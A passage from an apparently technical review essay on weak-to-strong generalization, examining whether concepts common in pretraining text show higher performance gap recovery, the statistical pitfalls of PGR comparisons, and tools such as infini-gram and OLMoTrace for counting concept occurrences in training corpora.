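The model with the clearer representation gained more accuracy but recovered less of its gap, so whether it recovered more depends on which measure is used. Two students are too few to establish a rule, and they trained for different lengths of time (20 passes for ResNet-50 and 5 for ViT-B/8).

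It is also unclear what kind of student Yao and colleagues trained. Their main text describes a linear head trained on the weak labels, on top of the frozen checkpoint. The probe is also a linear classifier on the checkpoint's last layer. If the main text is right, the student and the probe differ almost only in that the student learned from weak labels and the probe from correct ones. It would then be surprising if they did not correlate.

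The appendix, however, describes finetuning the models, with no mention of freezing. The learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and the single pass in batches of 16 (250 updates) also look more like finetuning of the whole network. Burns and colleagues used a learning rate a hundred times higher and 200 passes when they trained linear heads on language models. Full finetuning is therefore more likely, but the two descriptions conflict.

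There is also a smaller ambiguity about which models were probed. The captions for the probe results refer to the weak-to-strong models, but the text refers to pretrained checkpoints. The difference matters because weak finetuning can itself raise probe accuracy, as it did in the 2023 experiment.

None of this casts doubt on the finding that early checkpoints make poor students, but two closely related tasks are too few to show why recovery differs between tasks. Even if harmlessness became easier to elicit throughout pretraining as its probe improved, the probe might still not predict whether harmlessness or sentiment has the higher PGR in the finished model.

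### A threshold and a floor

The same paper offers a mathematical account of why pretraining might matter. Each input is a list of d numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution that is stretched by an amount λ along one direction, v. The correct answer depends only on where the input lies along a second direction, v*, which represents the target concept. The alignment between v and v* is ρ, the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them, so ρ is 1 when they lie along the same line and 0 when they are at right angles.

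Principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation in unlabelled data, stands in for pretraining. The student starts from that direction and then learns from the labels of a supervisor whose direction is only partly aligned with v*.

Without pretraining the student starts in a random direction. In a space of many dimensions this is almost at right angles to v*, with a typical overlap of about 1/√d, and the student fails to learn even from correct labels. If pretraining puts it close enough to v*, the pull of the labels towards the truth outweighs the supervisor's bias. The student's distance from the truth then shrinks towards a floor. In the bound that Yao and colleagues prove, the floor on the squared distance is

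7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²

where φ is the limit on the supervisor's bias, μ measures how steeply the loss curves upward around the truth, δ sets the step size and G bounds the noise in single updates. Halving the bias cuts its part of the floor to a quarter. The student's starting alignment does not appear in the floor at all. Once a concept is past the threshold, a clearer representation should speed up learning but need not improve where the student ends up. The relation between salience and recovery would then be steep in a narrow range and flat beyond it.

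λ is the closest thing in this model to prevalence, though that reading is not in the paper. A larger λ makes v easier to find, but the student benefits only if v is close to the target. In simulations with ρ = 0.1 the student failed however large λ was, and with λ = 0.05 it failed whatever the value of ρ.

The threshold is less rigid than the formal guarantee suggests. For three example functions, the guarantee covers only starting points within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the truth, but in simulations, starting points up to about 50 degrees away also worked. With a well-chosen learning rate, even a student that started out worse than its supervisor (ρ = 0.4) ended up better. The point at which a concept becomes elicitable may depend on the training recipe as well as on the representation.

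*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* assumes that pretraining gives the student something less exact, a small subspace of s dimensions that contains the target direction. The student then has to find the direction from weak labels. The number of training steps it needs grows as s^1.5, apart from logarithmic factors, however many dimensions the full input has. If a clearer concept is one with a smaller subspace, then a concept with s = 400 needs eight times as many steps, and so eight times as many weakly labelled examples, as a clearer one with s = 100.

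On this account, clarity mainly affects how many weak labels a student needs. A difference between tasks at 4,000 labels might therefore shrink at 40,000, which an experiment could check. But the theory doesn't guarantee that the student finds the direction more precisely than its supervisor did. It explains how a few weak labels can draw out a feature while the student keeps its other abilities, but not how the student outperforms its supervisor.

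### The supervisor's representation

Both theories treat the supervisor mainly as a source of error of a certain size. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* looks at how the supervisor's representation overlaps with the student's. It takes the part of the correct answers that the supervisor cannot express through its main representations, then keeps only what the student can express of that part. The size of what is left determines how far the student's predictions end up from those of the ceiling model.

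A simple example from the paper shows how errors pass from the weak model to the strong one. The correct answer is a random number y with mean 0 and variance 1. The weak model's main feature gets 60% of its variance from y and 40% from unrelated noise. Its best predictions from this feature are 0.6y plus some of the noise, with an average squared error of 0.4.

The student has a feature that is exactly y and none that tracks the noise. When it learns from the supervisor's predictions, only 0.6y carries over to new data. Its predictions are off by 0.4y, so its average squared error is 0.4², or 0.16, even though it fits the weak labels almost perfectly during training.

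The student would have an error of about 0 if it were trained on correct labels. Using errors instead of accuracies in the PGR formula gives (0.4 − 0.16)/0.4 = 0.6, which is the share of the supervisor's feature that comes from y. In general, if that share is η, the supervisor's error is 1 − η and the student's is (1 − η)², so PGR is exactly η. Recovery can therefore range from almost 0 to almost 1 depending on the supervisor, even though the student represents the concept perfectly in every case.

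The paper's example can be extended by giving the student a second clean feature that tracks the supervisor's noise. The student can then reproduce the supervisor's predictions exactly, including the noise, so its error is 0.4 and its PGR is 0, even though a linear probe for y would still be perfect.

Using SciQ, a dataset of science questions, Burns and colleagues trained supervisors on only the first few features of a mid-sized GPT-4 relative's activations, while the students could use more of them. A student could therefore imitate its supervisor's answers exactly, and it hardly improved on them despite having more features. Students with the same features did substantially better when the team instead trained them on correct labels, some of which were flipped at random to match the supervisor's accuracy. The representation of the truth was the same in both conditions, so its salience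 cannot explain the difference.

*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also turns its theory into a predictor that needs no labels. The researchers tested it in three settings:

- a chemistry model called MolBERT, supervised by 150 small transformers on three tasks of predicting molecular properties
- a text-embedding model, supervised by 22 others on two ethics datasets
- Qwen-7B, finetuned in full on the labels of 28 smaller language models for SciQ, Amazon reviews and Cosmos QA, a reading-comprehension dataset

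The predictor correlated strongly with the student's error in all three. It also correctly predicted cases that model size did not, such as small chemistry models that had been pretrained for longer and supervised better than larger ones.

This is the best evidence that representations can be used to predict the outcome of weak supervision, but it has little bearing on the second link. In each setting the student stayed the same and the supervisor varied, so the results show that some supervisors' representations suit a given student better than others'. The researchers predicted the student's error, which tends to fall with a better supervisor whether or not PGR rises. Their main comparisons tested the predictor against model size and the number of dimensions in the representation, but not against the supervisor's own accuracy, which is an obvious alternative predictor.

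The predictor uses no labels, which makes it convenient but unsuitable for comparing concepts. It depends only on the two models and the input texts, so if the same conversations were labeled once for honesty and once for politeness, both tasks would get the same score. The researchers suggest computing the measure on representations of a specific topic in future work, and they mention existing methods for extracting a direction for honesty. Computed that way, the measure could give the two tasks different scores.

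### Recovery without pretraining

A clear representation of the concept is not necessary for recovery. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves that weak labels can produce large gains in a student with no prior representation of the concept. The student is a small two-layer image network that starts from random weights, and its supervisor is a linear network too simple to learn part of the task.

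Their artificial data contain easy and hard signals. A dog's face, for example, might be an easy signal and its tail a hard one. Some images show only the face, some only the tail and some both. The supervisor can use the face, but on images with only a tail it does no better than chance. On images with both, it uses the face to give mostly correct labels, and the student can learn from these labelled images to recognise tails, even though the supervisor can't.

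This works only if enough images contain both signals. With little data, the student ends up memorising the labels, and whether that does harm depends on the amount of data. With plenty of data, its test error falls almost to zero early in training, but returns to nearly the supervisor's level if training continues until the student fits every weak label.

Yao and colleagues discuss this result and several similar proofs, in which the recovery comes from early stopping, regularization or the student's greater capacity. They accept that these proofs show what is possible, but maintain that language models need pretraining in practice. The two positions differ mostly in their assumptions. Yao and colleagues deliberately chose concepts that a randomly initialised student cannot learn even from correct labels, so the need for pretraining in their model follows largely from that choice. Oh and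 colleagues chose signals that a student can learn from scratch. Complex judgements about language are probably more like the concepts Yao and colleagues chose, and the failure of the early checkpoints supports this, but a few thousand examples might be enough to teach some simple classification tasks from scratch.

According to the proof, differences in recovery between tasks could also come from how often easy and hard cues occur together in the finetuning data. This frequency doesn't depend on the pretraining corpus, so a task whose concept is rare in the corpus could still have high PGR if the cues overlap in a helpful way in its examples.

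### From two links to a chain

Suppose that both links were sound. Merullo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between how often factual relations occur and how linearly a model represents them. The lowest R² among the probe values in the checkpoint study was 0.44, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.66. The product of these correlations, about 0.54, is the expected correlation between prevalence and recovery only if prevalence has no connection with recovery except through the representation.

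In general, two correlations a and b that share a middle variable guarantee only that the correlation between the ends is at least

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With correlations of 0.82 and 0.66, the minimum is 0.54 − 0.43, or about 0.11. If the second link instead had the highest R² in the checkpoint study, 0.90, the minimum would be about 0.6. If the second link stayed at 0.66 but the first fell to 0.42, the correlation for commonsense relations, the minimum would be about −0.4, so common concepts could show less recovery than rare ones. Two positive correlations guarantee a positive third correlation only when their squares add up to more than 1.

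Suppose the clarity of a representation depends equally on the concept's prevalence and simplicity, which are unrelated, and recovery depends on simplicity alone. Clarity then has a correlation of 0.71 with both prevalence and recovery, but prevalence and recovery are uncorrelated. Adding text about a complicated concept would make its representation clearer without changing recovery.

The lower limit of 0.11 also assumes that all three quantities were measured on the same set of cases, and here they were not. The 0.82 is a correlation across factual relations, while the 0.66 is a correlation across successive checkpoints on a single task. The middle variable also differs between the studies. In one it is the success of edits made with a linear rule for a relation, and in the other it is the accuracy of a classifier on pairs of chatbot replies. The two numbers therefore put no lower limit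 on the correlation between prevalence and recovery across tasks, which could be zero or negative.

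## Measuring recovery when tasks differ in difficulty and label quality

To find out whether common concepts recover better, a study has to measure prevalence and recovery on the same tasks. PGR is the obvious measure of recovery. One advantage is that random mistakes in the test labels of a two-choice task leave it unchanged on average, even though they pull every accuracy towards 50%. If a fifth of the labels were wrong, true accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% would be measured as 56%, 62% and 68%, and PGR would still be 0.5. So random disagreement among the raters who labelled the test items cannot by itself explain the low PGR in reward modelling.

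For comparing tasks, though, PGR has faults that could hide a real relationship with prevalence or produce a false one.

### Small gaps

PGR divides by the gap between the supervisor's score and the ceiling, which magnifies any error in the scores. With 1,000 test items and an accuracy of 75%, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is about 1.4 percentage points. An error that large in the student's score moves PGR by 0.07 when the gap is 20 points and by 0.34 when it is 4. The supervisor and ceiling scores also have chance errors, but testing all three models on the same items cancels part of the error.

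Test sets also differ in size, ranging from 638 to 5,000 items across the 19 datasets in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024). At 75% accuracy, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points for the smallest test set and 0.6 for the largest.

PGR is meaningless when the supervisor beats the ceiling, and *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats it as invalid in that case. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) reports PGR for several weak models but finds the differences in PGR between them uninformative.

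The noise probably depends on prevalence too. If the thresholds that Merullo and colleagues found for facts apply more widely, the gap will be small at both ends of the frequency range. PGR would then be least reliable for the most common and the rarest concepts, which are the most important ones to compare in a study of prevalence.

### How a better supervisor can lower PGR

The supervisor's score appears in both the numerator and the denominator of PGR. If the student stays at 70% and the ceiling at 80%, raising the supervisor's score from 60% to 65% lowers PGR from 0.50 to 0.33.

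This matters because the supervisor is a pretrained model as well, so a common concept should help it too. Suppose two tasks have the same ceiling, but one concern a rare concept and the other a common one:

| | Rare concept | Common concept |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 60% | 70% |
| Strong student | 72% | 74% |
| Strong ceiling | 80% | 80% |
| Student's gain over supervisor | 12 points | 4 points |
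| Student's distance below ceiling | 8 points | 6 points |
| PGR | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Both models have learned more about the common concept, and the student gets closer to its ceiling, yet PGR is lower. Judged by PGR, these two tasks would count as evidence against the prevalence hypothesis. The student would have needed 76% on the common concept to keep PGR at 0.60. In general, if the ceiling is fixed, the student must gain 1 − p points for every point the supervisor gains to hold PGR at p.

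The same arithmetic applies to chance errors. Suppose the true scores are 76%, 78% and 80% in every task, so the true PGR is always 0.5. If the choice of test items happens to lower the supervisor's measured accuracy by 1.35 points, PGR comes out at 0.63, and if it raises it by the same amount, PGR comes out at 0.25. A plot of PGR against supervisor accuracy would slope downwards even though the tasks are identical. Statisticians call this mathematical coupling, where two quantities correlate because the same measured number went into both. Adjusting PGR for the supervisor's measured accuracy would therefore build a false relationship into the analysis.

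Coupling does not always determine the result. PGR on the language tasks rose with supervisor size, so the students must have improved by more than enough to offset the coupling.

PGR also doesn't account for what the student could do before it was trained on weak labels. In chess, Burns and colleagues found that some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model without finetuning. PGR can still be positive in such a case, because it measures the student's improvement over its supervisor.

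*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) uses a second measure alongside PGR, the outperforming ratio. This is the strong model's error when trained on a limited set of correct labels, divided by the error of the weakly trained student. Both errors exclude the part that no model could avoid. A ratio above 1 means that the weak labels worked better than the small set of correct ones. The ratio does not include the supervisor's score, which removes the coupling. But a student that represents a concept clearly should also learn it well from a few correct labels, so prevalence could lower both errors and leave the ratio unchanged.

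A student could also score above the ceiling. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, weak training raised the students' average accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%. The supervisors averaged 79.2% and the ceiling models 86.3%. But the supervisors were right on some items that the ceiling models got wrong, and a model that combined the knowledge of both would have reached 89.2%. On these averages, PGR is 0.46 against the usual ceiling and 0.33 against the combined one. The difference between the two ceilings presumably varies from task to task.

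### Which variables to adjust for

A causal diagram helps researchers decide what to hold constant. Prevalence affects the supervisor's accuracy, the ceiling, and how readily the student picks up the concept. The supervisor's accuracy and the kind of mistakes it makes then affect the student. Difficulty also affects the supervisor, the student, and the ceiling, and it may be correlated with rarity. Tensor calculus, for example, is harder than addition, and people write less about it.

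That makes difficulty a confounder, a variable that affects the outcome and is associated with the supposed cause but doesn't result from it. A study should adjust for difficulty, either by comparing tasks of similar difficulty or by including it in a regression. It should also adjust for the answer format, the number of training examples and the training recipe wherever these differ between tasks.

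The supervisor's accuracy needs different treatment because it lies on the path from prevalence to recovery. If common concepts produce better supervisors, and better supervisors produce better students, adjusting for supervisor accuracy removes part of prevalence's effect. Adjusting for the student's probe accuracy would be worse still, because under the hypothesis prevalence works through salience, and the adjustment would remove the effect being tested. The ceiling is also partly a result of prevalence, and PGR adjusts for it automatically.

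Whether to control for supervisor accuracy depends on the question. A developer who wants to know which concepts will recover poorly, for whatever reason, should not control for it. The hypothesis is narrower because it concerns the student's representation, so testing it means finding out whether more text about a concept in the student's corpus would improve recovery if the weak labels stayed the same.

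Statistically adjusting for label quality can distort the apparent effect of prevalence. Suppose a supervisor scores 60% on rare, hard concepts, and gains 10 points if the concept is common and another 10 if it is easy. Among the tasks where it scores 70%, every common concept is hard and every rare one is easy. If easy tasks also recover better, prevalence will look harmful in this group. A researcher would notice this only with a good measure of difficulty.

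Burns and colleagues tried three such measures:

- For chess, they used the puzzle's Elo rating, which comes from human attempts to solve it. This does not depend on the corpus, but a puzzle that is easy for people can be hard for a model.
- For language tasks, they used the size of the smallest model that consistently got an item right after training on correct labels.
- They also had GPT-4 judge which of two questions was easier and turned many such judgements into ratings. These matched other measures of difficulty fairly well on MATH, but not on some language tasks. GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder, although the extra context may make them easier for small models.

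The second measure would be a poor control because a small model may fail on an item when the concept is rare in pretraining data, so adjusting for it would remove some of the effect of prevalence. Human success rates are safer, though people also find unfamiliar subjects hard.

### Error rates and kinds of error

The quality of the weak labels limits what a student can gain. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that the student's improvement over its supervisor has an upper limit that grows with the square root of the distance between their predictions. The limit is simpler for accuracy, where a student that disagrees with its supervisor on 8% of items can be at most 8 percentage points more accurate.

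Label quality depends on the kind of errors as well as their rate, since students recover far more from random errors than from systematic ones they can imitate. In one SciQ experiment, Burns and colleagues took labels from a supervisor whose mistakes the student could reproduce exactly, then flipped some of the labels at random. The student ended up about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips, so it had removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

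This can distort PGR. Suppose a supervisor is right 80% of the time, the ceiling is 90%, and flipping one label in six at random lowers the labels' accuracy to 70%. A student that reaches 80% has a PGR of 0.5 if the baseline is the labels' accuracy, and 0 if it is the supervisor's. PGR could be distorted in a similar way without artificial flips. If a supervisor's mistakes are close to random on one task and systematic on another, PGR will differ even if the student represents both concepts equally well.

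The kind of error also affects how long a student should train. When the errors were all on the longest prompts, students began to copy them much sooner than they copied the errors of a real weak model. When the errors were random, students often kept improving until training ended. Training for the same number of passes on every task can therefore stop some students before they begin copying errors and others after. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point, which requires correct labels to identify, gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end and 10 points higher than stopping according to the weak labels. A study of prevalence could easily mistake an effect this large for a difference between concepts.

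How easily a student imitates errors also depends on the student. Larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students, even though the training rewarded both for agreeing.

One control might be to train a probe on the student's activations, before any weak training, to predict where the supervisor will be wrong. If the probe does well, the errors follow a pattern that the student could learn. Counting how many of the supervisor's errors the finished student repeats would not work as a control, because that count is almost the same thing as recovery.

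### Overlap density

Shin and colleagues attribute recovery to the finetuning data. In their account, the student learns a hard pattern from items that also contain an easy one. Overlap density is the share of items that contain both patterns. Oh and colleagues later proved a similar mechanism for images of dogs' faces and tails.

Real datasets do not come with their patterns marked, so the team had to estimate them. They classed an item as hard-only if the supervisor had low confidence in its answer. They classed each remaining item as overlapping if its vector representation lined up closely with that of at least one hard-only item, and as easy-only otherwise. They set both cut-offs with an algorithm that looks for abrupt changes in the scores.

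In the main experiment, Qwen1.5 0.5B supervised linear probes on top of Llama 3 8B. For each of the 19 datasets, the team built equal-sized training sets in which the proportion of overlapping items ranged from 0 to 100%. Students generally did better as this proportion rose. They stayed below their supervisor on some datasets, matched or slightly beat it on others, and came close to the ceiling on the rest.

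The estimated overlap ranged from 77% for Amazon product reviews to 13% for PAWS, which asks whether two sentences made of nearly the same words mean the same thing. It was 46% for SciQ and 40% for the HH-RLHF preference data. Prevalence might well rank the two extremes in the same order, because the web has many product reviews and few sentence pairs like those in PAWS. Either overlap or prevalence could therefore explain a study that finds more recovery on reviews than on PAWS.

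The experiment varied overlap within each dataset, so it does not establish that overlap explains the differences between datasets. Varying overlap may also have changed label quality. The team identified hard-only items by the supervisor's low confidence, so replacing them with overlapping items probably removed many wrong labels. An experiment with artificial data partly addresses this concern by showing that accurate labels were not enough without overlap. Adding easy-only items, whose labels were mostly right, did not help students with hard-only items.

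Overlap density is hard to place in the causal diagram. A pattern counts as hard only if the supervisor can't use it, and a supervisor trained on more text about a concept can use more patterns. To that extent, overlap is a result of prevalence, and adjusting for it would remove part of prevalence's effect. However, overlapping items that the team found with a small neural network also helped XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, which gives some support to treating overlap as a property of the data.

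### Similarity between supervisor and student

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* proposes a different predictor, which is how far the supervisor and the student already make the same mistakes. Its measure builds on a simple formula:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two models that are each right on 90% of the items in a two-choice task would give the same answer on 82% of items if their errors were independent (81% both right and 1% both wrong). If they actually agree on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5. The paper's full measure uses the probabilities that the models assign to each answer instead of only their top choices.

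The researchers paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion and trained every pair on 15 language tasks, for a total of 180 runs. Before the weak training began, they measured how similar each student was to its supervisor on each task. Similarity had a correlation of −0.85 with the student's gain, so students tended to gain more on tasks where they had been less similar to their supervisor. Adjusting for the difference in accuracy between the two models weakened the correlation to −0.35 and reduced the share of variation explained from 72% to 12%.

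Part of the −0.85 correlation may be another case of coupling. The paper's averages measure gains from the student's starting accuracy. On a two-choice task, a student that starts out guessing has a similarity of about 0 to any supervisor and the most room to improve. A few tasks like this could produce a strong negative correlation even if the supervisor had no special knowledge to pass on. The 180 runs also share the same 15 tasks and seven models, so they provide much less independent evidence about tasks than 180 independent runs would. The researchers say they have not established causation.

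They provide more direct evidence by sorting the test items according to which models got them right. On items that only the ceiling model got right, students were right 71.9% of the time. On items that only the supervisor got right, students were right 42.2% of the time, whereas a student identical to the ceiling model would have scored zero. The researchers conclude that students learn something from their supervisors beyond what correct labels would have brought out. This is plausible, but 42.2% probably overstates the effect, because a second ceiling model trained with a different random seed would also get some of those items right.

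Similarity between supervisors' and students' mistakes could even reverse the relationship that the prevalence hypothesis predicts. In a study of 130 language models, more capable models made more similar mistakes. If more text about a concept also made mistakes more similar, students would gain less from weak labels on common concepts. The study compared models rather than concepts, so this is only a possibility.

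### Alternatives to comparing PGR

All the alternatives require the three accuracies for each task, which nobody can work out from a published PGR. The most flexible one is to predict the student's accuracy with a regression:

student = a + b₁ × supervisor + b₂ × ceiling + b₃ × log(prevalence)

Difficulty and other confounders can be added as further terms. This method doesn't divide by the gap, so a task with a small gap cannot produce an extreme value. A constant PGR of p is the special case in which a = 0, b₁ = 1 − p, b₂ = p and b₃ = 0.

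In the earlier example, the supervisor rose from 60% to 70% and the student from 72% to 74%. Whether this is evidence for or against an effect of prevalence depends on b₁. If students typically gain 0.4 points for each point their supervisor gains, the expected student score is 76%, so 74% is evidence against an effect. If they typically gain 0.1 points, the expected score is 73%, so 74% is evidence for one. Training students with several supervisors on each task would be a good way to estimate b₁, because prevalence and difficulty stay the same within a task.

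The regression still adjusts for supervisor and ceiling accuracy, both of which prevalence affects. Fitting it with and without these terms would show how much the estimate for prevalence depends on them. Random errors in the measured accuracies also make the adjustment incomplete.

With synthetic labels, the researcher sets the supervisor's accuracy directly and doesn't need to adjust for it. A study of prevalence could flip correct labels, as Burns and colleagues did, until the labels for every task are 70% accurate. Choosing which labels to flip is difficult. Students remove random errors so easily that recovery might be high on every task, and Burns and colleagues warn that such errors are very unlike human ones. Flipping the labels of the longest prompts makes the errors systematic, but prompt length may be related to the answer in one task and not in another.

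A compromise would be to correct randomly chosen mistakes in real supervisors' labels until the labels for every task are equally accurate. A supervisor with 60% accuracy makes 40 mistakes per 100 items, and correcting 10 of them raises the accuracy to 70%. The remaining mistakes are still natural, although the student may find a partly corrected pattern harder to imitate. Adding random errors to the better supervisors' labels would not work as well, because the mixed-error experiment on SciQ suggests that students would not imitate those errors.

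The easiest remedy is to exclude tasks with small gaps. If the gap must be at least 10 points, a 1.4-point error in the student's score changes PGR by at most 0.14. But this might mainly exclude the most common and the rarest concepts. Some tasks near the cutoff would also qualify only because chance widened their measured gap. Researchers can avoid this second problem by using separate test items to decide which tasks to keep. They could instead keep all the tasks and weight each by the square of its gap, so that a 20-point gap counts 25 times as much as a 4-point one, but this still favours concepts of intermediate prevalence.

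The last option is to score the student only on items that the supervisor got wrong. The supervisor's score on these items is zero in every task, so differences in its accuracy no longer affect the calculation directly. But the items that a better supervisor gets wrong are harder, so if supervisors are better on common concepts, students would face a harder test on those than on rare ones. There are also fewer items to score. With 1,000 test items and a supervisor that is 90% accurate, only 100 remain, and the standard error of the student's score rises to as much as 5 percentage points. On a two-choice task, a student that guesses will correct about half of the supervisor's errors, so the study must also report how many of the supervisor's right answers the student kept.

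Mistakes in the test labels distort this score much more than they distort PGR. Suppose a supervisor is truly right on 90% of the items in a two-choice task, and 5% of the test labels are wrong at random. Then 14% of the items will look like supervisor errors, but the supervisor was right on nearly a third of them. A student that also answers those items correctly will appear to have copied a mistake. This would be a serious problem for reward modelling, where raters often disagree. Counting only the items where the ceiling model agreed with the label, as in the 71.9% figure above, should remove many of the mislabelled ones.

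## Counting how often a concept appears in pretraining text

The comparison needs a measure of prevalence as well as a score for recovery. Several open models come with their full pretraining text, but public corpora are not always searchable. *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025) reports that the search function on Hugging Face, a site that hosts many such corpora, does not work on collections of a dozen terabytes. Researchers have built tools that count any string in a corpus of that size, often in a fraction of a second, but it is harder to choose strings that stand for a concept such as harmfulness.

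### How infini-gram counts a string

Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built their search engine on a suffix array. This is a list of every position in a text, sorted by the words that start there. In "to be or not to be", with the words numbered from 0 to 5, the sorted list looks like this:

| Place in list | Position | Text from that position on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | be |
| 2 | 1 | be or not to be |
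| 3 | 3 | not to be |
| 4 | 2 | or not to be |
| 5 | 4 | to be |
| 6 | 0 | to be or not to be |

The index stores only the text and the column of positions. Because the list is sorted, all the positions where a phrase occurs are next to each other. To count "to be", the engine finds the first and last entries that begin with it, here the fifth and sixth, so the count is 2. It finds each one by binary search, checking the middle of the list, discarding the half that can't contain the entry, and repeating with the other half. Each search of a list of 1.4 trillion positions takes about 40 steps.

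The real index uses tokens instead of words and sorts them by their ID numbers. Each token takes 2 bytes and each position 5, so the index needs 7 bytes per token. The index for RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, takes up about 10 terabytes, and one machine with 128 processors built it in two days. Counting a phrase in it takes about 20 milliseconds on average, whether the phrase has two tokens or a thousand.

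Infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, the documentation for its public query service, gives the example of counting "University of Washington" in RedPajama. The engine converts the phrase into three tokens, finds the first and last match in each piece of the index, works out the number of matches between them, and adds up the results. The phrase appears exactly 2,349,754 times, or about 1.7 times per million tokens. The count took less than a millisecond of processing time.

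### What exact matching misses

The engine counts strings, so a search for "harmful" misses a warning that a stunt "could get someone killed". It also doesn't distinguish between word senses, so a search for "sentiment" will return many articles about investors' confidence in the stock market.

Negated sentences belong in a count of a concept, because a sentence like "This plant is not harmful" is still about harmfulness. Negation matters if a study counts positive and negative verdicts separately. A researcher can then subtract the count for "not harmful" from the count for "harmful", although this misses looser forms such as "I wouldn't call it harmful".

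Searching by token causes less obvious errors. A match has to begin and end at token boundaries, so a search for "harm" may include "harmless" if the tokenizer splits that word into "harm" and "less". Capitalized words usually have different tokens from their lowercase forms, so "Harmful" at the start of a sentence needs its own search.

Infini-gram also supports OR searches, which match any of several terms, and AND searches, which match terms that appear near each other. In an AND search, neighbouring terms can be at most 100 tokens apart by default, and the user can raise this to 1,000. If a term has more than 50,000 matches, the engine estimates the count from a random subset of 50,000 documents. According to the documentation, this estimate may be zero even for a pair of ordinary words such as "birds" and "oil". The user can raise the 50,000-match limit to 500,000, but many words for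 a common concept will exceed that too.

### Other search tools

*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) uses Elasticsearch, a general-purpose search engine, and can count how many documents contain two terms anywhere, but it finds only exact matches. Indexing a large corpus takes a few days, and keeping the index running is expensive.

Neither tool shows how often two terms had appeared together by a given checkpoint, so Merullo and colleagues wrote Batch Search. It searches the data as the model received it during training, in batches of fixed-length token sequences. It records every appearance of the chosen terms and counts a co-occurrence when two of them are in the same sequence. Searching about 2 trillion tokens for 10,000 terms took 900 processors about a day. Infini-gram could count 10,000 single terms in a few minutes, but only for the corpus as a whole.

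For the final OLMo checkpoint, the team compared Batch Search with the document counts from *What's In My Big Data?* The correlation was 0.99 and the line of best fit had a slope of 0.94, so Batch Search typically found about 6% fewer co-occurrences. The counts differ because many documents are longer than a training sequence. If a long article mentions France at the start and Paris at the end, the two words may fall into separate sequences, in which case the model never trains on them together. Batch Search can also count a pair whose words come from different documents, if parts of both documents are in the same sequence. A difference of 6% would hardly change how concepts rank, so document counts should be good enough for a finished model, but a study of checkpoints needs Batch Search or something like it.

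In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) made the index much smaller by compressing the text and storing only some of the positions. Their index is 0.44 times the size of the corpus. For the Pile, that is about 0.6 terabytes, compared with 2.7 for infini-gram, which uses 7 bytes per token. But searches are slower, so a long query on the largest corpus can take 25 seconds, and searching for two terms together is impractical. The tool also matches characters instead of tokens, so a search for "harm" also counts "charming" and "pharmacy" unless the user adds a space before and after the word.

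OLMoTrace starts from a model's answer and looks for its wording in the training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

1. Find every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data and is not part of a longer match.
2. Keep the stretches made up of the least common tokens, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch.
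4. Merge stretches that overlap and excerpts that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how well their words match the question and the answer.

OLMoTrace takes about 4.5 seconds to process an answer of average length. It is a poor measure of prevalence because it retrieves at most ten documents, whether a phrase occurs 11 times or 11 million times. It could still help researchers find phrases worth counting. Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the model's answer.

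As of June 2026, infini-gram's public service offered 13 indexes, including the Pile, Dolma 1.7 and the full training data of several OLMo 2 models (about 4.6 trillion tokens per model). None covered Dolma 3, the training corpus of the newer Olmo 3. According to a tutorial from the cloud company DigitalOcean, OLMoTrace works with Olmo 3, so Ai2, which develops these models, probably has an index of Dolma 3. In July 2026, infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* listed ten indexes: the Pile's training and validation sets, the web corpus DCLM-baseline, and seven monthly web crawls from 2025.

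### Text that names, displays or judges

A count can be exact and still measure the wrong kind of text. A passage can name a concept, display it, or judge a case by it:

| | Sentiment | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Names it | "The firm sells software for sentiment analysis." | "The council debated harmful content online." |
| Displays it | "I loved every minute of this film." | A post on how to read a partner's messages in secret |
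| Judges a case by it | "Two stars out of five", at the end of a review | A moderator's note: "Removed because it helps people stalk their partners." |

Text that judges specific cases, such as a review with a star rating, is the pretraining text most similar to the weak labels used in finetuning, because both attach a verdict to an example. A model pretrained on millions of rated reviews has seen something very close to labelled sentiment data. If prevalence does make a concept easier to elicit, this kind of text probably contributes most. This is a conjecture, but it fits the finding in *LECAT* that explanatory contexts taught a small model things that repetition did not.

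Text that displays sentiment tends to judge it too, because a review usually has a rating. But much harmful writing appears without comment, and the judgements of harmfulness are elsewhere, in moderation rules, court rulings and advice columns. Filtering toxic pages out of a corpus therefore removes a lot of text that displays harmfulness but may leave most of the text that judges it.

A study could measure prevalence by counting uses of a concept's name, matches to a list of phrases, places where a concept word appears close to typical cases, or documents that a classifier picks out of a random sample. The procedures below for checking these measures are proposals, and their example figures are invented.

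### Counting the name

The simplest measure counts the words that name the concept, such as "sentiment" or "harmful". It mostly finds text that mentions the concept by name. Spangher and colleagues found no relationship between this measure and acquisition.

Precision is the share of matches that concern the intended concept. To estimate it, two people could read 200 matching passages and mark the relevant ones. They have to draw the passages at random because a suffix array sorts its matches by the words that follow, so the first 200 matches for "harmful" might all continue in nearly the same way. If precision is 80%, a sample of 200 estimates it with a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

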